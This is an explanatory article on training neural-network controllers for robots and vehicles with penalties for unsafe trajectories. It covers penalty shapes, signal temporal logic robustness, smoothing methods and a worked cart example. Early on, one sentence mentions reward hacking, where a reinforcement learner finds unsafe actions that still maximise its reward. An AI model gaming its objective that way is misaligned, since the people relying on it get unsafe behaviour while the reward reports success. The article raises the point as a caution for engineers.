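# Training neural controllers with penalties for unsafe trajectories

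## The controller, the specification and the training loss

A neural controller, or policy, is a neural network that takes the current state of a system, such as a vehicle's position and speed, and outputs a control input, such as a steering angle. Engineers train these networks for robots, aircraft and cars that are too complicated for a hand-written control law. One way to make such a controller safer is to simulate it during training, measure how badly each simulated trajectory violates a safety requirement, and add a penalty for the violation to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Training then has to balance safety against the controller's other goals, such as reaching a destination quickly.

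Penalty methods for constrained optimisation are older than neural controllers. To minimise q(x) subject to r(x) < 0, they minimise q(x) + h(r(x)), where h is large wherever the constraint fails. Deshmukh, Kapinski and colleagues (2020) name this method as an inspiration for their own penalties in *Learning Deep Neural Network Controllers for Dynamical Systems with Safety Guarantees*. Control engineers use the same device, called soft constraints, in model predictive control, which solves an optimisation problem at every time step to plan a short sequence of inputs and then applies only the first. In *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies with Guarantees*, Drgoňa, Tuor and Vrabie (2022) trained a network in advance on the cost and constraint penalties of such a planner, so that no optimisation problem has to be solved at run time. In reinforcement learning,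 where a controller learns from a numerical reward, designers often write safety into the reward by hand. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that this can lead to reward hacking, in which the algorithm learns unsafe or unrealistic actions that nevertheless maximise the expected reward.

### The closed loop and what counts as safe

Write x(t) for the state of the system at time step t and u(t) for the control input. Then

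x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), with u(t) = π_θ(x(t)).

Here f is a model of the system, π_θ is the network, and θ stands for the network's trainable parameters, its weights and biases. The two equations form a closed loop, in which the controller's output changes the state and the changed state is the controller's next input. Small errors can build up this way, so a network that looks reasonable one input at a time may still steer the system into an unsafe state. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, raised this problem with earlier verification work, which bounded a network's output for a given range of inputs but left out the system it controlled.

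A rollout is the trajectory produced by running the equations forward from one starting state for a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. Without noise, each starting state has exactly one rollout. The survey *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) includes a random disturbance in f, so the same starting state can lead to many different trajectories.

A safety specification needs an initial set X₀, the states from which the controller has to be safe, and an unsafe set X_u, the states that the system must never enter, such as collisions. For every x(0) in X₀ and every t ≥ 0, x(t) must lie outside X_u. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this definition in discrete time and requires that the two sets do not overlap. Some tasks need more than avoidance, such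 as visiting A within ten steps and then staying out of B. These can be specified in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and timing.

The specification covers every initial state in X₀, which is usually an infinite set, and every time step, without end. A simulation covers one initial state for a finite number of time steps.

### A cart with one parameter

The smallest network that Deshmukh and colleagues trained had 41 parameters. A cart on a straight track can make do with one, and it is simple enough to solve on paper. The cart starts somewhere in [0, 0.5]. At each step the controller moves it half of the remaining way to a set point θ, so u(t) = 0.5(θ − x(t)) and

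x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.5(θ − x(t)).

The goal is at 1, but positions above 0.8 are unsafe. The performance cost is (θ − 1)², and θ is the only trainable parameter.

The distance to the set point halves at every step, so x(t) = θ − (θ − x(0))/2^t. If θ is at least 0.5, the position rises towards θ and never passes it, so the cart is safe for all time as long as θ is at most 0.8. The cost falls as θ increases to 1, so the best safe choice is θ = 0.8, with a cost of 0.04. Training on the performance cost alone would lead to θ = 1, and the cart would be over the limit by its third step from anywhere in the initial set.

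Even here, the horizon affects whether a rollout includes a violation. With θ = 0.81, which is slightly too high, a cart that starts at 0.5 is at about 0.791 after four steps and crosses the limit on the fifth, reaching 0.8003. A four-step rollout would therefore show no violation. A cart that starts at 0 needs seven steps to cross the limit.

### The general loss

Most versions of the method fit one formula:

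L(θ) = average over x(0) of [ J(x(0), θ) + λ · p(v(x(0), θ)) ]

J is the performance cost of the rollout that starts at x(0). The violation v is zero if the rollout satisfies the specification and grows with the severity of the breach. The penalty function p turns the violation into a penalty, and the penalty weight λ sets how much that penalty counts relative to J. Gradient descent lowers L by repeatedly computing its slope with respect to each parameter in θ and moving that parameter slightly downhill.

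Drgoňa and colleagues use almost the same loss, averaged over sampled starting states and the steps of each rollout. Their J is the squared distance from a reference trajectory plus a term that penalizes control effort. Their constraint penalties apply the ReLU function, max(0, z), to each state and input constraint, so a constraint adds to the loss only when it is violated. *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control* (Wu and Drgoňa, 2026) keeps the same structure, with separate weights for performance, state constraints, input constraints and the state at the end of the horizon.

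Averaging the loss over starting states gives rare failures little weight. If one state in a thousand leads to a crash, its penalty is divided by a thousand. Deshmukh and colleagues instead take the maximum over starting states, so the loss is low only if the worst starting state has a low cost.

Anyone who sets up such a loss has five choices to make:

1. The measure of violation, v. For the cart it could be the furthest distance past 0.8, or the sum of the distances over all steps, or something else again.
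2. The shape of the penalty, p. A ReLU is zero until the limit and rises after it. A logarithmic barrier acts earlier, growing without bound as a trajectory that is still safe approaches the limit. Wu and Drgoňa use both types.
3. The weight, λ, which is in effect an exchange rate between safety and performance.
4. The gradient method. Drgoňa and colleagues differentiate through the whole rollout, step by step. Other methods estimate the slope from sampled values of the loss, and Deshmukh and colleagues do without gradients altogether: they search for good parameters with a particle swarm, which only needs to evaluate the loss.
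5. The initial states from which to simulate. In *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025), training draws a new random batch from the initial set at every gradient step. One can also add the particular states from which the controller has failed.

Two variants change what the penalty applies to. One penalises failures of a barrier certificate, a function of the state with a zero level that trajectories cannot cross to reach the unsafe set. The other replaces single rollouts with the reachable set, which contains every state the closed loop can occupy at a given time.

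### Why the specification cannot be the loss

Penalising the verdict itself, 0 if the trajectory is safe and 1 if it is not, would be simpler than using a violation measure, but gradient descent could not use the penalty. On the cart, the loss would be (θ − 1)² for θ up to 0.8 and (θ − 1)² + λ above it. For any λ greater than 0.04, the minimum is correctly at θ = 0.8, but gradient descent does not stop there. The verdict is constant on each side of the limit, so whatever the value of λ, the gradient comes only from the performance cost and leads towards θ = 1. From θ = 0.5, with a step size of 0.1, descent passes through 0.6, 0.68, 0.744 and 0.795, crosses the limit to 0.836, and continues towards 1.

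Matheu, Damera and colleagues (2026) state in *Differentiable Ternary Temporal Logic Semantics with Polynomial Surrogate Networks* that a specification's verdict is piecewise constant in the trajectory, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the boundaries between verdicts.

A yes/no score doesn't work for ordinary gradient descent through a rollout, but it can still be used for training if noise is added and the gradient is estimated from the score's values rather than its slopes. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) shows why, using a step function with random noise added to its input. The average over the noise is a smooth curve with a usable slope, but each individual sample has slope zero. Averaging the samples' slopes therefore gives an estimate of zero with zero variance, so the error can't be detected from the spread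 of the samples. An estimator that uses the function's values gets the gradient right on average, though often with much more noise. Drgoňa and colleagues keep the yes/no score for checking the trained controller. They simulate it from sampled starts and count the rollouts that satisfy every constraint.

*Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) sets out two requirements for a graded score that stands in for the verdict. The score should be sound, meaning that a low loss guarantees that the network satisfies the specification, and complete, meaning that a network that satisfies the specification gets a low loss. For the cart, the overshoot max(0, θ − 0.8) meets both requirements, since it is zero exactly when the cart is safe. The full training loss does not, because it also includes the performance cost. With λ = 1 and a penalty equal to the overshoot, the safe setting θ = 0.5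 has a loss of 0.25, while the unsafe setting θ = 0.85 has a loss of 0.0725. A low training loss is therefore not evidence of safety by itself, and one has to check the penalty term separately.

### Soft penalties and hard constraints

A penalty increases the loss when the controller violates a constraint. If crossing the limit reduces the rest of the loss by more than the penalty adds, the minimum of the loss lies on the unsafe side. A hard constraint rules out every controller that violates it, however well that controller performs. Brunke and colleagues grade safety constraints by strength. The weakest grade, the soft penalty, relaxes the requirement c ≤ 0 to c ≤ ε and adds a penalty on ε to the objective. The next grade requires the constraint to hold with at least a stated probability, and the strongest requires it to hold at every time step.

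Papers often write the training problem with its constraints listed under the objective, which can mislead readers into thinking the constraints are hard. *SD-DPC* (2026) uses this notation but explains that in practice only the penalties in the loss enforce the constraints.

Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, tested controllers on a simulated point robot that has to reach a goal among three obstacles. They trained an ordinary network with a penalty of 100 times the ReLU of each constraint breach, and compared it with networks whose final layer moves any forbidden output onto the permitted set. Both the penalty and the final layer act on the control input at each state, not on whole trajectories. Over five training runs, the penalised network broke constraints in 2.67% of test cases on average, while the networks with the added layer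 never broke them. HardNet, an earlier design for enforcing constraints that works only if the constraints are linearly independent, did no better than the penalty, at 2.97%.

The zero result for the method of Zhao and colleagues depends on having a valid control barrier function from the start, which marks out a set of states that the system can always stay inside. The method was also slower, taking about 11 seconds over the test set, compared with 0.44 seconds for the ordinary network.

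### Training for safety and proving it

If a training run ends with a penalty of exactly zero, this shows only that a finite number of rollouts stayed safe up to a finite horizon. The specification requires much more, and proving that a controller meets it is normally a separate step with separate tools. Sun and colleagues start from a finished controller that steers a robot from laser-scanner images, and compute a set of starting states from which no trajectory can hit an obstacle. Deshmukh and colleagues alternate between training and proof. After each round of training, a solver searches for a state at which the safety condition fails, and they accept the controller only once the solver has proved that no such state exists. They could not complete this process for a pole balanced on a moving cart, a system with four state variables.

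Papers that train with penalties tend to acknowledge that this does not guarantee the learned controller will always meet the specification. *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control* (2023) states this limitation of its own penalty term, but reports that the controller met the specification at a high rate without much tuning. *Vehicle* (2024), which describes a tool for turning a written specification into a loss, gives the same warning. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) therefore follows penalty training with formal verification and a statistical guarantee.

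Some recent papers report safety guarantees from training alone, but only under certain conditions. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) has a theorem that a training loss of exactly zero certifies safety if the barrier certificate is a monotone network, meaning one whose output can only move one way as the inputs increase. Wu and Drgoňa describe guarantees from offline training alone as an open problem and claim to have solved it for their setting, with a deterministic guarantee from a finite number of training samples. Their proof assumes limits on how sharply the system, the constraints and the network can respond to a change of state. It also makes the strong assumption that from every safe start some sequence of inputs satisfies a barrier condition throughout. For example, Deshmukh and colleagues give a two-dimensional system that no controller can hold inside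 the unit circle, because at one point on the edge the state is moving outwards and the control input has no effect on that motion.

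## Measuring how badly a trajectory violates a specification

For the simplest specification, "always stay safe", each time step has a margin, which is the distance left before the limit and is negative once the system has crossed it. A rollout produces one margin per step, but the loss requires a single number for the whole rollout. Two candidates are the largest violation and the sum of the violations over all steps.

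The deepest violation and the sum of violations over all steps can rank two trajectories differently. A trajectory that goes 0.3 over the limit for one step scores 0.3 on both measures. One that stays 0.05 over for ten steps scores 0.05 on the deepest violation and 0.5 on the sum. Which ranking is right depends on the hazard. Depth matters most if the limit is a wall, but a long, mild violation of a motor's temperature limit may do more damage than a short, sharp one.

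The sum also grows with the length of the rollout. Suppose the cart starts at 0.5 with its set point at 0.9. Its deepest overshoot is about 0.1 whether the rollout has ten steps or fifty, but the sum is 0.70 after ten steps and 4.7 after fifty. Lengthening the horizon at a fixed λ therefore gives safety more weight, probably unintentionally. Dividing the sum by the number of steps, as Drgoňa and colleagues do, removes this effect, but then a brief violation in a long rollout adds almost nothing to the penalty.

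Both scores are zero for every safe trajectory, so neither distinguishes a near miss from a trajectory that stays far from any violation. The smallest margin over the rollout does, because it is the clearance at the closest approach when positive and the depth of the worst violation when negative. It also extends to specifications that require more than avoidance.

### Signal temporal logic and robustness

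Maler and Nickovic introduced signal temporal logic (STL) in 2004 to monitor quantities that vary over time. In 2010, Donzé and Maler gave it a graded score called robustness. The basic unit of a formula is a predicate, a condition of the form g(x) ≥ 0. For example, g could be the distance to an obstacle minus the required clearance. Larger formulas combine predicates, and their robustness is computed from the robustness of their parts. The definitions below come from *SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026). In them, ρ is robustness and [a, b] is a window of time steps counted from the current step t.

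| Formula | Holds when | Robustness at step t |
|---|---|---|
| g(x) ≥ 0 | the predicate holds now | g(x(t)) |
| not φ | φ fails | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | both hold | the smaller of the two |
| φ or ψ | at least one holds | the larger of the two |
| always φ in [a, b] | φ holds at every step of the window | minimum of ρ(φ) over the window |
| eventually φ in [a, b] | φ holds at some step of the window | maximum of ρ(φ) over the window |
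| φ until ψ in [a, b] | ψ holds at some step s of the window, and φ holds at every step from t to s | maximum over s of min{ρ(ψ, s), smallest ρ(φ) from t to s} |

The trajectory satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative. A minimum compares its inputs directly, so they have to be on the same scale, and a margin in metres is not comparable with one in metres per second. In one of their examples, Damera and colleagues solve this by dividing each distance or speed margin by its own threshold.

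"Until" is the hardest of these to read and causes the most trouble later. For example, a robot arm must stay out of a zone until it picks up a part, which it must do between steps 2 and 22. Its zone margin is 0.3 at step 0, −0.1 at step 1, when it cuts a corner, and 0.2 from then on. Its pick margin is −1 for the first two steps and 0.5 afterwards, because the arm has reached the part and is waiting there. For each of the 21 possible pick times, the inner minimum includes every zone margin so far, so the −0.1 at step 1 gives all of them a score of −0.1. The robustness is the maximum of these scores, which is also −0.1.

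A rollout must also be long enough to cover the time windows in the formula. Matheu and colleagues point out that a task still unfinished at the end of the horizon is neither satisfied nor violated, although it counts as false in ordinary true-or-false logic. They use a third verdict, "unknown", and smooth the verdict instead of the robustness by adding noise to the predicates and computing the probability that the verdict is "true". They then maximise the logarithm of that probability.

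### One sample receives the whole gradient

In the example, the value −0.1 comes from the zone margin at step 1. A small change to the arm's position at any other step doesn't affect the robustness, so the gradient with respect to the trajectory is zero except at step 1. Kogkalidis (2026), in *Backward through Time, Algebraically*, calls this "selection" and found that other ways of grading a temporal formula also had problems. Some clamp their values at 0 or 1, which erases the gradient on long trajectories. Others multiply degrees of truth between 0 and 1. If a condition holds to degree 0.9 at each of 100 steps, "always" holds to degree 0.9 to the power 100, or about 0.00003, and the gradient becomes tiny too.

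A gradient that acts on one sample can leave an optimiser stuck. Uzun, Elango and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures*, planned a path of nine positions from (0, 0) to (8, 0), with moves of at most 1.5, in which at least one position had to lie inside a circle. On the initial path, the second position was the closest to the circle, so it received almost all of the gradient. But the circle was more than one move from the start, so the second position could not reach it. The optimiser kept adjusting that position and ended with a path that missed the circle, although a later position could have reached it.

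Uzun and colleagues optimised the positions along a single path. A neural controller uses the same parameters at every step, so correcting one sample also moves the others, which may make the problem less severe.

### Smoothing the minimum and the maximum

The usual remedy is to replace each maximum with a smooth function called log-sum-exp:

smooth max(z₁, …, z_m) = (1/β) · log(e^(βz₁) + … + e^(βz_m))

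The smooth minimum is −smooth max(−z₁, …, −z_m). The parameter β > 0 sets the sharpness. Every sample now gets some of the gradient, in proportion to e^(βz) for a maximum and e^(−βz) for a minimum, so the samples closest to the maximum or minimum get the most.

The sum inside the logarithm is at least its largest term and at most m times that term. Taking the logarithm and dividing by β shows that the smooth maximum is never below the true maximum and exceeds it by at most log(m)/β. With m = 100 samples, β = 10 and margins in metres, the error can reach 0.46 metres, which happens when all the samples are equal.

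The smooth minimum underestimates the true minimum by up to the same amount. "Always stay safe" uses only a minimum, so a positive smoothed score still guarantees that every sample is safe. Formulas with "or", "eventually" or "until" use a maximum, which the smooth maximum overestimates. A trajectory can therefore violate such a formula and still get a positive score, so the smoothed score is not sound for these formulas.

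*Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis, 2023) defines a counterpart to soundness called reverse-soundness, which means that a negative value always indicates a violation of the formula. Log-sum-exp robustness has neither property at any finite β, though it approaches both as β grows. A sound alternative keeps the smooth minimum but replaces the maximum with an average of the samples, weighted by e^(βz). An average can't exceed the largest sample, so this version never overestimates robustness. Welikala and colleagues also propose a reverse-sound version, which keeps the smooth maximum and replaces the minimum with a weighted average. It suits a search for failures, where a negative score should prove that the trajectory violates the formula.

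The arm example shows that log-sum-exp can give a positive robustness to a trajectory that violates the specification. With β = 10, the smooth minimum puts each of the 21 pick times slightly below −0.1, and the smooth maximum then adds roughly 0.3 because the 21 candidates are nearly tied. The result is about +0.16, even though the arm was 0.1 inside the zone, so a loss that penalises only negative robustness would not penalise this rollout. Damera and colleagues prove that "until" produces such ties whenever the deepest violation comes before the window opens and the second condition holds throughout the window. This happens with any robot that makes an early mistake and then waits in the right place.

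Subtracting the largest possible error, log(m)/β, from each smooth maximum makes the score sound again. For the arm, the corrected score is −0.14. Raising β shrinks the error but concentrates the gradient on fewer samples, and a very large β brings back the selection problem.

### Keeping the gradient on the violating samples

Subtracting a constant doesn't change a gradient, so the sound log-sum-exp spreads its gradient just as the plain one does. Every sample keeps a share, however small, and on a long horizon these shares add up. Suppose that k samples violate the limit equally and N others are better by a gap Δ. Damera and colleagues give the violating samples' combined share as

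k / (k + N·e^(−βΔ)).

With 20 violating samples, a gap of 0.05 and β = 10, the violating samples receive 25% of the gradient if there are 100 other samples and 3% if there are 1,000. In both cases, most of the gradient goes to making the waiting period a little safer. A larger β would correct this if the gap were known, but the gap depends on the trajectory, and nobody knows it when choosing β.

Uzun and colleagues propose an averaging measure. When all the margins are positive, it replaces the minimum with something close to their geometric mean. Otherwise it uses minus the root mean square of the violations, counting safe samples as zero. The result always has the same sign as the exact robustness, so the measure is sound. On the path problem, the same optimiser succeeded with this measure because the measure pulled all nine positions towards the circle, and one of the later ones reached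 it.

While there is a violation, safe samples get no gradient from this measure, as they should, but they still count in the denominator. The derivatives on the violating samples add up to 0.45 when there are 20 such samples out of 100, but only 0.14 when there are 20 out of 1,000. The value is also harder to interpret than a margin. Damera and colleagues got 1.69 from an older averaging measure, generalised-mean robustness, on a path that cleared its obstacle by 0.3 m.

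Their own proposal, from October 2026, smooths the maximum in another way. It chooses non-negative weights p₁, …, p_m that add up to one, so as to maximise

Σ pᵢzᵢ − (γ/2) Σ pᵢ².

Without the second term, all the weight would go to the largest sample. The second term penalizes concentration, so nearly tied samples share the weight. The solution is a known operation called sparsemax, with pᵢ = max(0, zᵢ − τ)/γ, where the threshold τ makes the weights sum to one. Samples below τ get a weight of exactly zero. Damera and colleagues then shift the result by a constant so that it never exceeds the true maximum, and build the minimum the same way.

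The score is sound, and each operator errs by at most γ/2 however many samples it covers, whereas the bound for log-sum-exp grows with log(m). Errors add up through nested operators, so "until", which has two, can err by up to γ. In the arm example, sparsemax gives exactly −0.1 for any γ up to 0.3, because the violating sample is far enough below the rest to take all the weight.

The violating samples' share of the gradient at each operator is at least min{1, kΔ/γ}. This bound does not depend on N, so lengthening the horizon can't push the share below it. With k = 20 violating samples and a gap of Δ = 0.05, they account for the whole gradient for any γ up to 1.

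### The test on a robot arm

Damera and colleagues compared the measures on a simulated seven-joint arm that shares a table with a person. The arm must stay out of a ball-shaped zone, reserved for the person's reach, until it picks up a part. In four initial trajectories, the arm overshot into the zone for about a third of a second (18 or 19 samples) and then waited at the pick position. The researchers lengthened the wait so that the task took 10, 20, 40 or 80 seconds, raising the number of waiting samples from 287 to 3,787. They set the log-sum-exp and sparsemax measures to the same worst-case error, 0.2 per operator. The exact robustness was −0.05 in every case.

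| Measure | Score at 10 s (exact: −0.050) | Weight on violating samples, 10 s | Weight on violating samples, 80 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log-sum-exp | +0.023 | 0.216 | 0.036 |
| Sound log-sum-exp | −0.177 | 0.216 | 0.036 |
| Generalised mean, near an average | −0.0006 | 0.024 | 0.0024 |
| Generalised mean, near the minimum | −0.029 | 0.588 | 0.467 |
| Sparsemax | −0.220 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Plain log-sum-exp misclassified the violating trajectory as safe. The sound version's weight on the violating samples fell from 0.22 to 0.04 as the task lengthened from 10 to 80 seconds, while sparsemax's weight on them stayed at 1.

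The weights made a difference when the researchers then optimised the arm's motor torques over horizons of up to 40 seconds. The median run first satisfied the "until" requirement after one or two updates with sparsemax at every horizon, but took between 4.5 and 19.5 updates with the sound log-sum-exp, increasing with the horizon. However, the generalised mean near the minimum was as quick as sparsemax, even though its weight was well below 1. The solver rescales every gradient to the same length, so a small gradient doesn't slow the optimisation if it points in the right direction.

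Sparsemax's score for the violating trajectory, −0.220, is the furthest below the exact value. Because of this underestimation, an optimiser that requires a non-negative score will reject some safe trajectories. At 40 seconds, 3 of 32 sparsemax runs never met their own constraint. A sample with zero weight also has no effect on the score, even when it is about to become the critical one. On the path problem of Uzun and colleagues, sparsemax with a small γ would probably get stuck, since it too would put all the weight on the second position.

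The two groups disagree about whether concentration on a few samples is a defect, and the answer seems to depend on the operator. An "eventually" requirement can be satisfied at any step in its window, so it helps to consider several candidate steps. When an "always" requirement fails, it fails because of particular steps, and those are the ones that need to change.

All of this concerns trajectory optimisation. Damera and colleagues adjusted a sequence of inputs from one known starting state and did not train a network. They argue that a policy gradient needs the same two properties, soundness and a weight that doesn't fade, but they did not test this with a policy gradient. Soundness may matter less when training a network, because one can compute the exact robustness of any number of rollouts afterwards. In their setting, the solver accepts a trajectory based on the smoothed score alone.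 *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes a smoothed robustness that it acknowledges is unsound, and reports that it outperformed the earlier averaging measures on several benchmarks.

### From robustness to a training loss

A simple way to train a network on robustness is to maximise the average robustness over random starting states. Hashimoto, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) do this with log-sum-exp smoothing in *Neural Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Encoder-Decoder Structured Networks*. They also average over random formulas, because their network takes the formula as an input and must handle new ones.

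Averaging raw robustness lets a large margin in one place offset a violation in another. A controller that scores 1.0 from one starting state and −0.2 from another averages 0.4. This is higher than the average for a controller that scores 0.3 from both, although only the second controller is safe.

In *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control*, Yue Meng and Chuchu Fan avoid this by capping the credit. Their loss for one rollout is

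max(0, r − ρ̃),

where ρ̃ is the log-sum-exp robustness and r is a target margin, set to 0.5. A rollout with a robustness of 0.5 or more contributes nothing further, so training turns to the harder starting states. In the example, the unsafe controller now has an average loss of 0.35 and the safe one 0.2. The performance cost beside this penalty is often the distance to a goal.

The target also compensates for the smoothing error. Meng and Fan use a sharpness of 500 and rollouts of 10 to 25 steps, so each operator is off by less than 0.01. The smoothed robustness is unsound near zero, but zero loss requires a value of at least 0.5, and a few errors of that size cannot raise a violating rollout that far. Horizons this short also limit how much of the gradient can go into waiting time.

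Meng and Fan's network has three layers of 256 units. It takes the current state and outputs a sequence of control inputs. They trained it on 50,000 starting states, which took 2 to 12 hours on one graphics processor. Once trained, the network replaces the optimiser in model predictive control.

Some formulas need additional state variables. After one step, "stay at A from step 5 to step 10" becomes "stay at A from step 4 to step 9", and a network whose only input is the robot's position can't track how much time has passed. Meng and Fan add timers to the state. Hashimoto and colleagues instead give their controller the past states as well as the present one.

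The six test tasks were driving through intersections under traffic rules, a maze with goals and obstacles, two ship-steering problems, a robot that has to recharge its battery, and a seven-joint arm. The success rate was the share of time steps from which the next short stretch of trajectory satisfied the formula. Excluding the cross-entropy method, which searches by repeated sampling, the network beat the best alternative by 20% on the harder ship task, 45% on the battery robot and 8% on the arm, and came within 3% of the best on the three easier tasks. The cross-entropy method did slightly better than the network on both ship tasks and the battery robot, and much worse on the other three. The network was 10 to 100 times faster at run time than model predictive control and dedicated STL solvers.

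Meng and Fan varied the settings on the driving task and found that the target margin r mattered a good deal. With r = 0, so that training stopped raising the smoothed robustness once it reached zero, accuracy on new starting states was 78.8%. It was 91.2% at r = 0.1 and 95.7% at r = 0.5, and raising r further, up to 1.0, brought no sizable gain. Any sharpness from 10 to 10,000 worked about equally well, but at 1 accuracy fell to 54.2%. A sharpness of 1 allows an error of log(m), which is more than 2 for rollouts of this length and therefore much larger than a target margin of 0.5. Accuracy also rose with the number of starting states, from 66.3% with 200 to 83.6% with 800.

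None of these figures is 100%, and the trained network did poorly when conditions changed. On the harder ship task, Meng and Fan moved one obstacle off the centreline and enlarged another, changes that were absent from training. The network alone was safe in only 6% of cases. Adding a backup policy raised safety to 100% and accuracy on the full formula from 54% to 85%. The backup checks each predicted trajectory, and when it finds a violation, it tries many alternative actions and keeps the best. If none satisfies the whole formula, it settles for meeting the safety requirements alone. The improvement came from this run-time search on the exact problem, so it is little evidence for the penalty.

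### Violations between the samples

Every score described so far is computed from the trajectory at separate moments. If a simulation samples every 0.1 seconds, a vehicle travelling at 2 m/s moves 0.2 m per step. It can pass through a wall 0.1 m thick between two samples, and the deepest violation, the sum and the robustness will all indicate that the trajectory is safe. Damera and colleagues state that their guarantees do not cover what happens between samples. Uzun and colleagues mention a reformulation that enforces constraints in continuous time, but it handles only the "always" operator, so they imposed their specifications only at the sampled points.

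For plain avoidance, a large enough distance margin at every sample rules out a collision between samples. If the vehicle's speed is at most V and the samples are h seconds apart, it is never more than h/2 seconds from a sample, and so never more than Vh/2 metres from a sampled position. A margin of more than Vh/2 is therefore enough. Damera and colleagues also tested their measures on a simulated wheeled robot with a top speed of 1 m/s and samples every 0.1 seconds, for which the required margin is 0.05 m. The trajectory optimised with sparsemax met this requirement, staying 0.087 m outside the forbidden region, but the one optimised with the sound log-sum-exp fell short at 0.045 m.

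## The shape of the penalty

The penalty function p converts each rollout's margin into a term of the loss. Gradient descent depends more on the slope of p than on its value. Just outside the limit, the slope has to outweigh any performance the controller gains by crossing. A nonzero slope just inside the limit moves the controller away from it before any violation happens.

The margin d is positive for a safe trajectory, and −d is the size of the violation for an unsafe one. In the table, "slope" means the increase in the penalty per unit of margin lost.

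| Shape | Formula | Safe side (d > 0) | Unsafe side (d < 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 1 if d < 0, otherwise 0 | value 0, slope 0 | value 1, slope 0 |
| Hinge | max(0, −d) | value 0, slope 0 | value equal to the violation, slope 1 |
| Squared hinge | max(0, −d)² | value 0, slope 0 | violation squared, slope twice the violation |
| Exponential | e^(−kd) | value below 1, slope fading as d grows | value above 1, slope above k and rising |
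| Logarithmic barrier | −log d | slope 1/d, unbounded as d approaches 0 | undefined |
| Relaxed logarithmic barrier | −log d if d > δ, otherwise e^(1 − d/δ) − 1 − log δ | same as the barrier until d falls to δ, finite after that | finite, slope at least e/δ |

The step is the yes/no verdict. Gradient descent can't use it because its gradient is zero wherever it is defined. "Hinge" is the usual name in optimisation for the ReLU penalty. The relaxed barrier is the version in *Neural ODEs as Feedback Policies for Nonlinear Optimal Control* (Sandoval, Petsagkourakis and del Rio-Chanona, 2022), adapted from one that Feller and Ebenbauer proposed in 2014 for model predictive control. The relaxed barrier's two pieces have the same value and slope where they meet, at d = δ.

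Every penalty shape takes a coefficient in the loss. Raising the hinge coefficient λ reduces violations, while raising a barrier's coefficient, written τ here, pushes an already safe trajectory further from the limit. Barrier methods therefore usually start with a large τ and lower it.

### The shapes on the cart

The cart's limit is 0.8, and its performance cost is (θ − 1)². In a long rollout the cart ends up practically at its set point, so d = 0.8 − θ from every starting state. At the limit, the performance cost falls at a rate of 0.4 per unit of θ, and the penalty has to offset that slope.

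With a hinge penalty, the loss beyond the limit is (θ − 1)² + λ(θ − 0.8), and its slope is 2(θ − 1) + λ. If λ = 0.2, the slope is zero at θ = 0.9, so training ends with a violation of 0.1. If λ is at least 0.4, the loss rises from the limit onwards, so the minimum is at exactly θ = 0.8 however large λ is.

A squared hinge has slope 2λ(θ − 0.8), which is zero at the limit. The performance cost still has a slope there, so the minimum of their sum always exceeds the limit, by 0.2/(1 + λ). This violation is 0.1, 0.02 and 0.002 for weights λ of 1, 9 and 99, so each tenfold reduction requires roughly ten times the weight.

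The logarithmic barrier keeps the set point on the safe side of the limit. If the gap between them is g, the slopes balance when τ = 2g(0.2 + g). A τ of 0.06 leaves a gap of 0.1, and a τ of 0.0042 leaves a gap of 0.01.

| Penalty | Coefficient | Final θ | Distance past the limit | Performance cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Hinge | 0.4 or more | 0.8 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Squared hinge | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
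| Squared hinge | 9 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.0324 |
| Squared hinge | 99 | 0.802 | 0.002 | 0.0392 |
| Exponential, k = 10 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Exponential, k = 10 | 0.163 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.09 |
| Logarithmic barrier | 0.06 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.09 |
| Logarithmic barrier | 0.0042 | 0.79 | −0.01 | 0.0441 |
| Relaxed barrier, δ = 0.05 | 0.0042 | 0.822 | 0.022 | 0.0316 |
| Relaxed barrier, δ = 0.01 | 0.0042 | 0.79 | −0.01 | 0.0441 |

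With the exponential penalty, the cart also reaches the limit of 0.8 without crossing it, but only at a weight of 0.04, whereas the hinge achieves this at every weight from 0.4 up. Under the exponential, the cart crosses the limit at smaller weights and stays short of it at larger ones.

With the relaxed barrier, the minimum can fall on either side of the limit. The barrier's slope at the limit is its coefficient times e/δ, so on the cart the minimum is safe only if δ is at most about 6.8 times the coefficient. Lowering the coefficient to move the minimum closer to the limit, as one would with an ordinary barrier, makes the result unsafe unless δ is lowered too.

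### When a hinge is exact

A penalty is exact if, at some finite weight, its minimiser satisfies the constraint exactly. On the cart, the hinge is exact and the squared hinge is not. Burke (1991), in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*, traces exact penalties to papers by Eremin in 1966 and Zangwill in 1967. Zangwill (1967), in *Non-Linear Programming Via Penalty Functions*, replaced a constrained problem with a sequence of unconstrained ones that penalise any breach of the constraints. His convergence proof covers general problems, but his strongest result is for maximising a concave function, or equivalently minimising a convex (bowl-shaped) one, where a single unconstrained problem, or at most a finite sequence of them, is enough.

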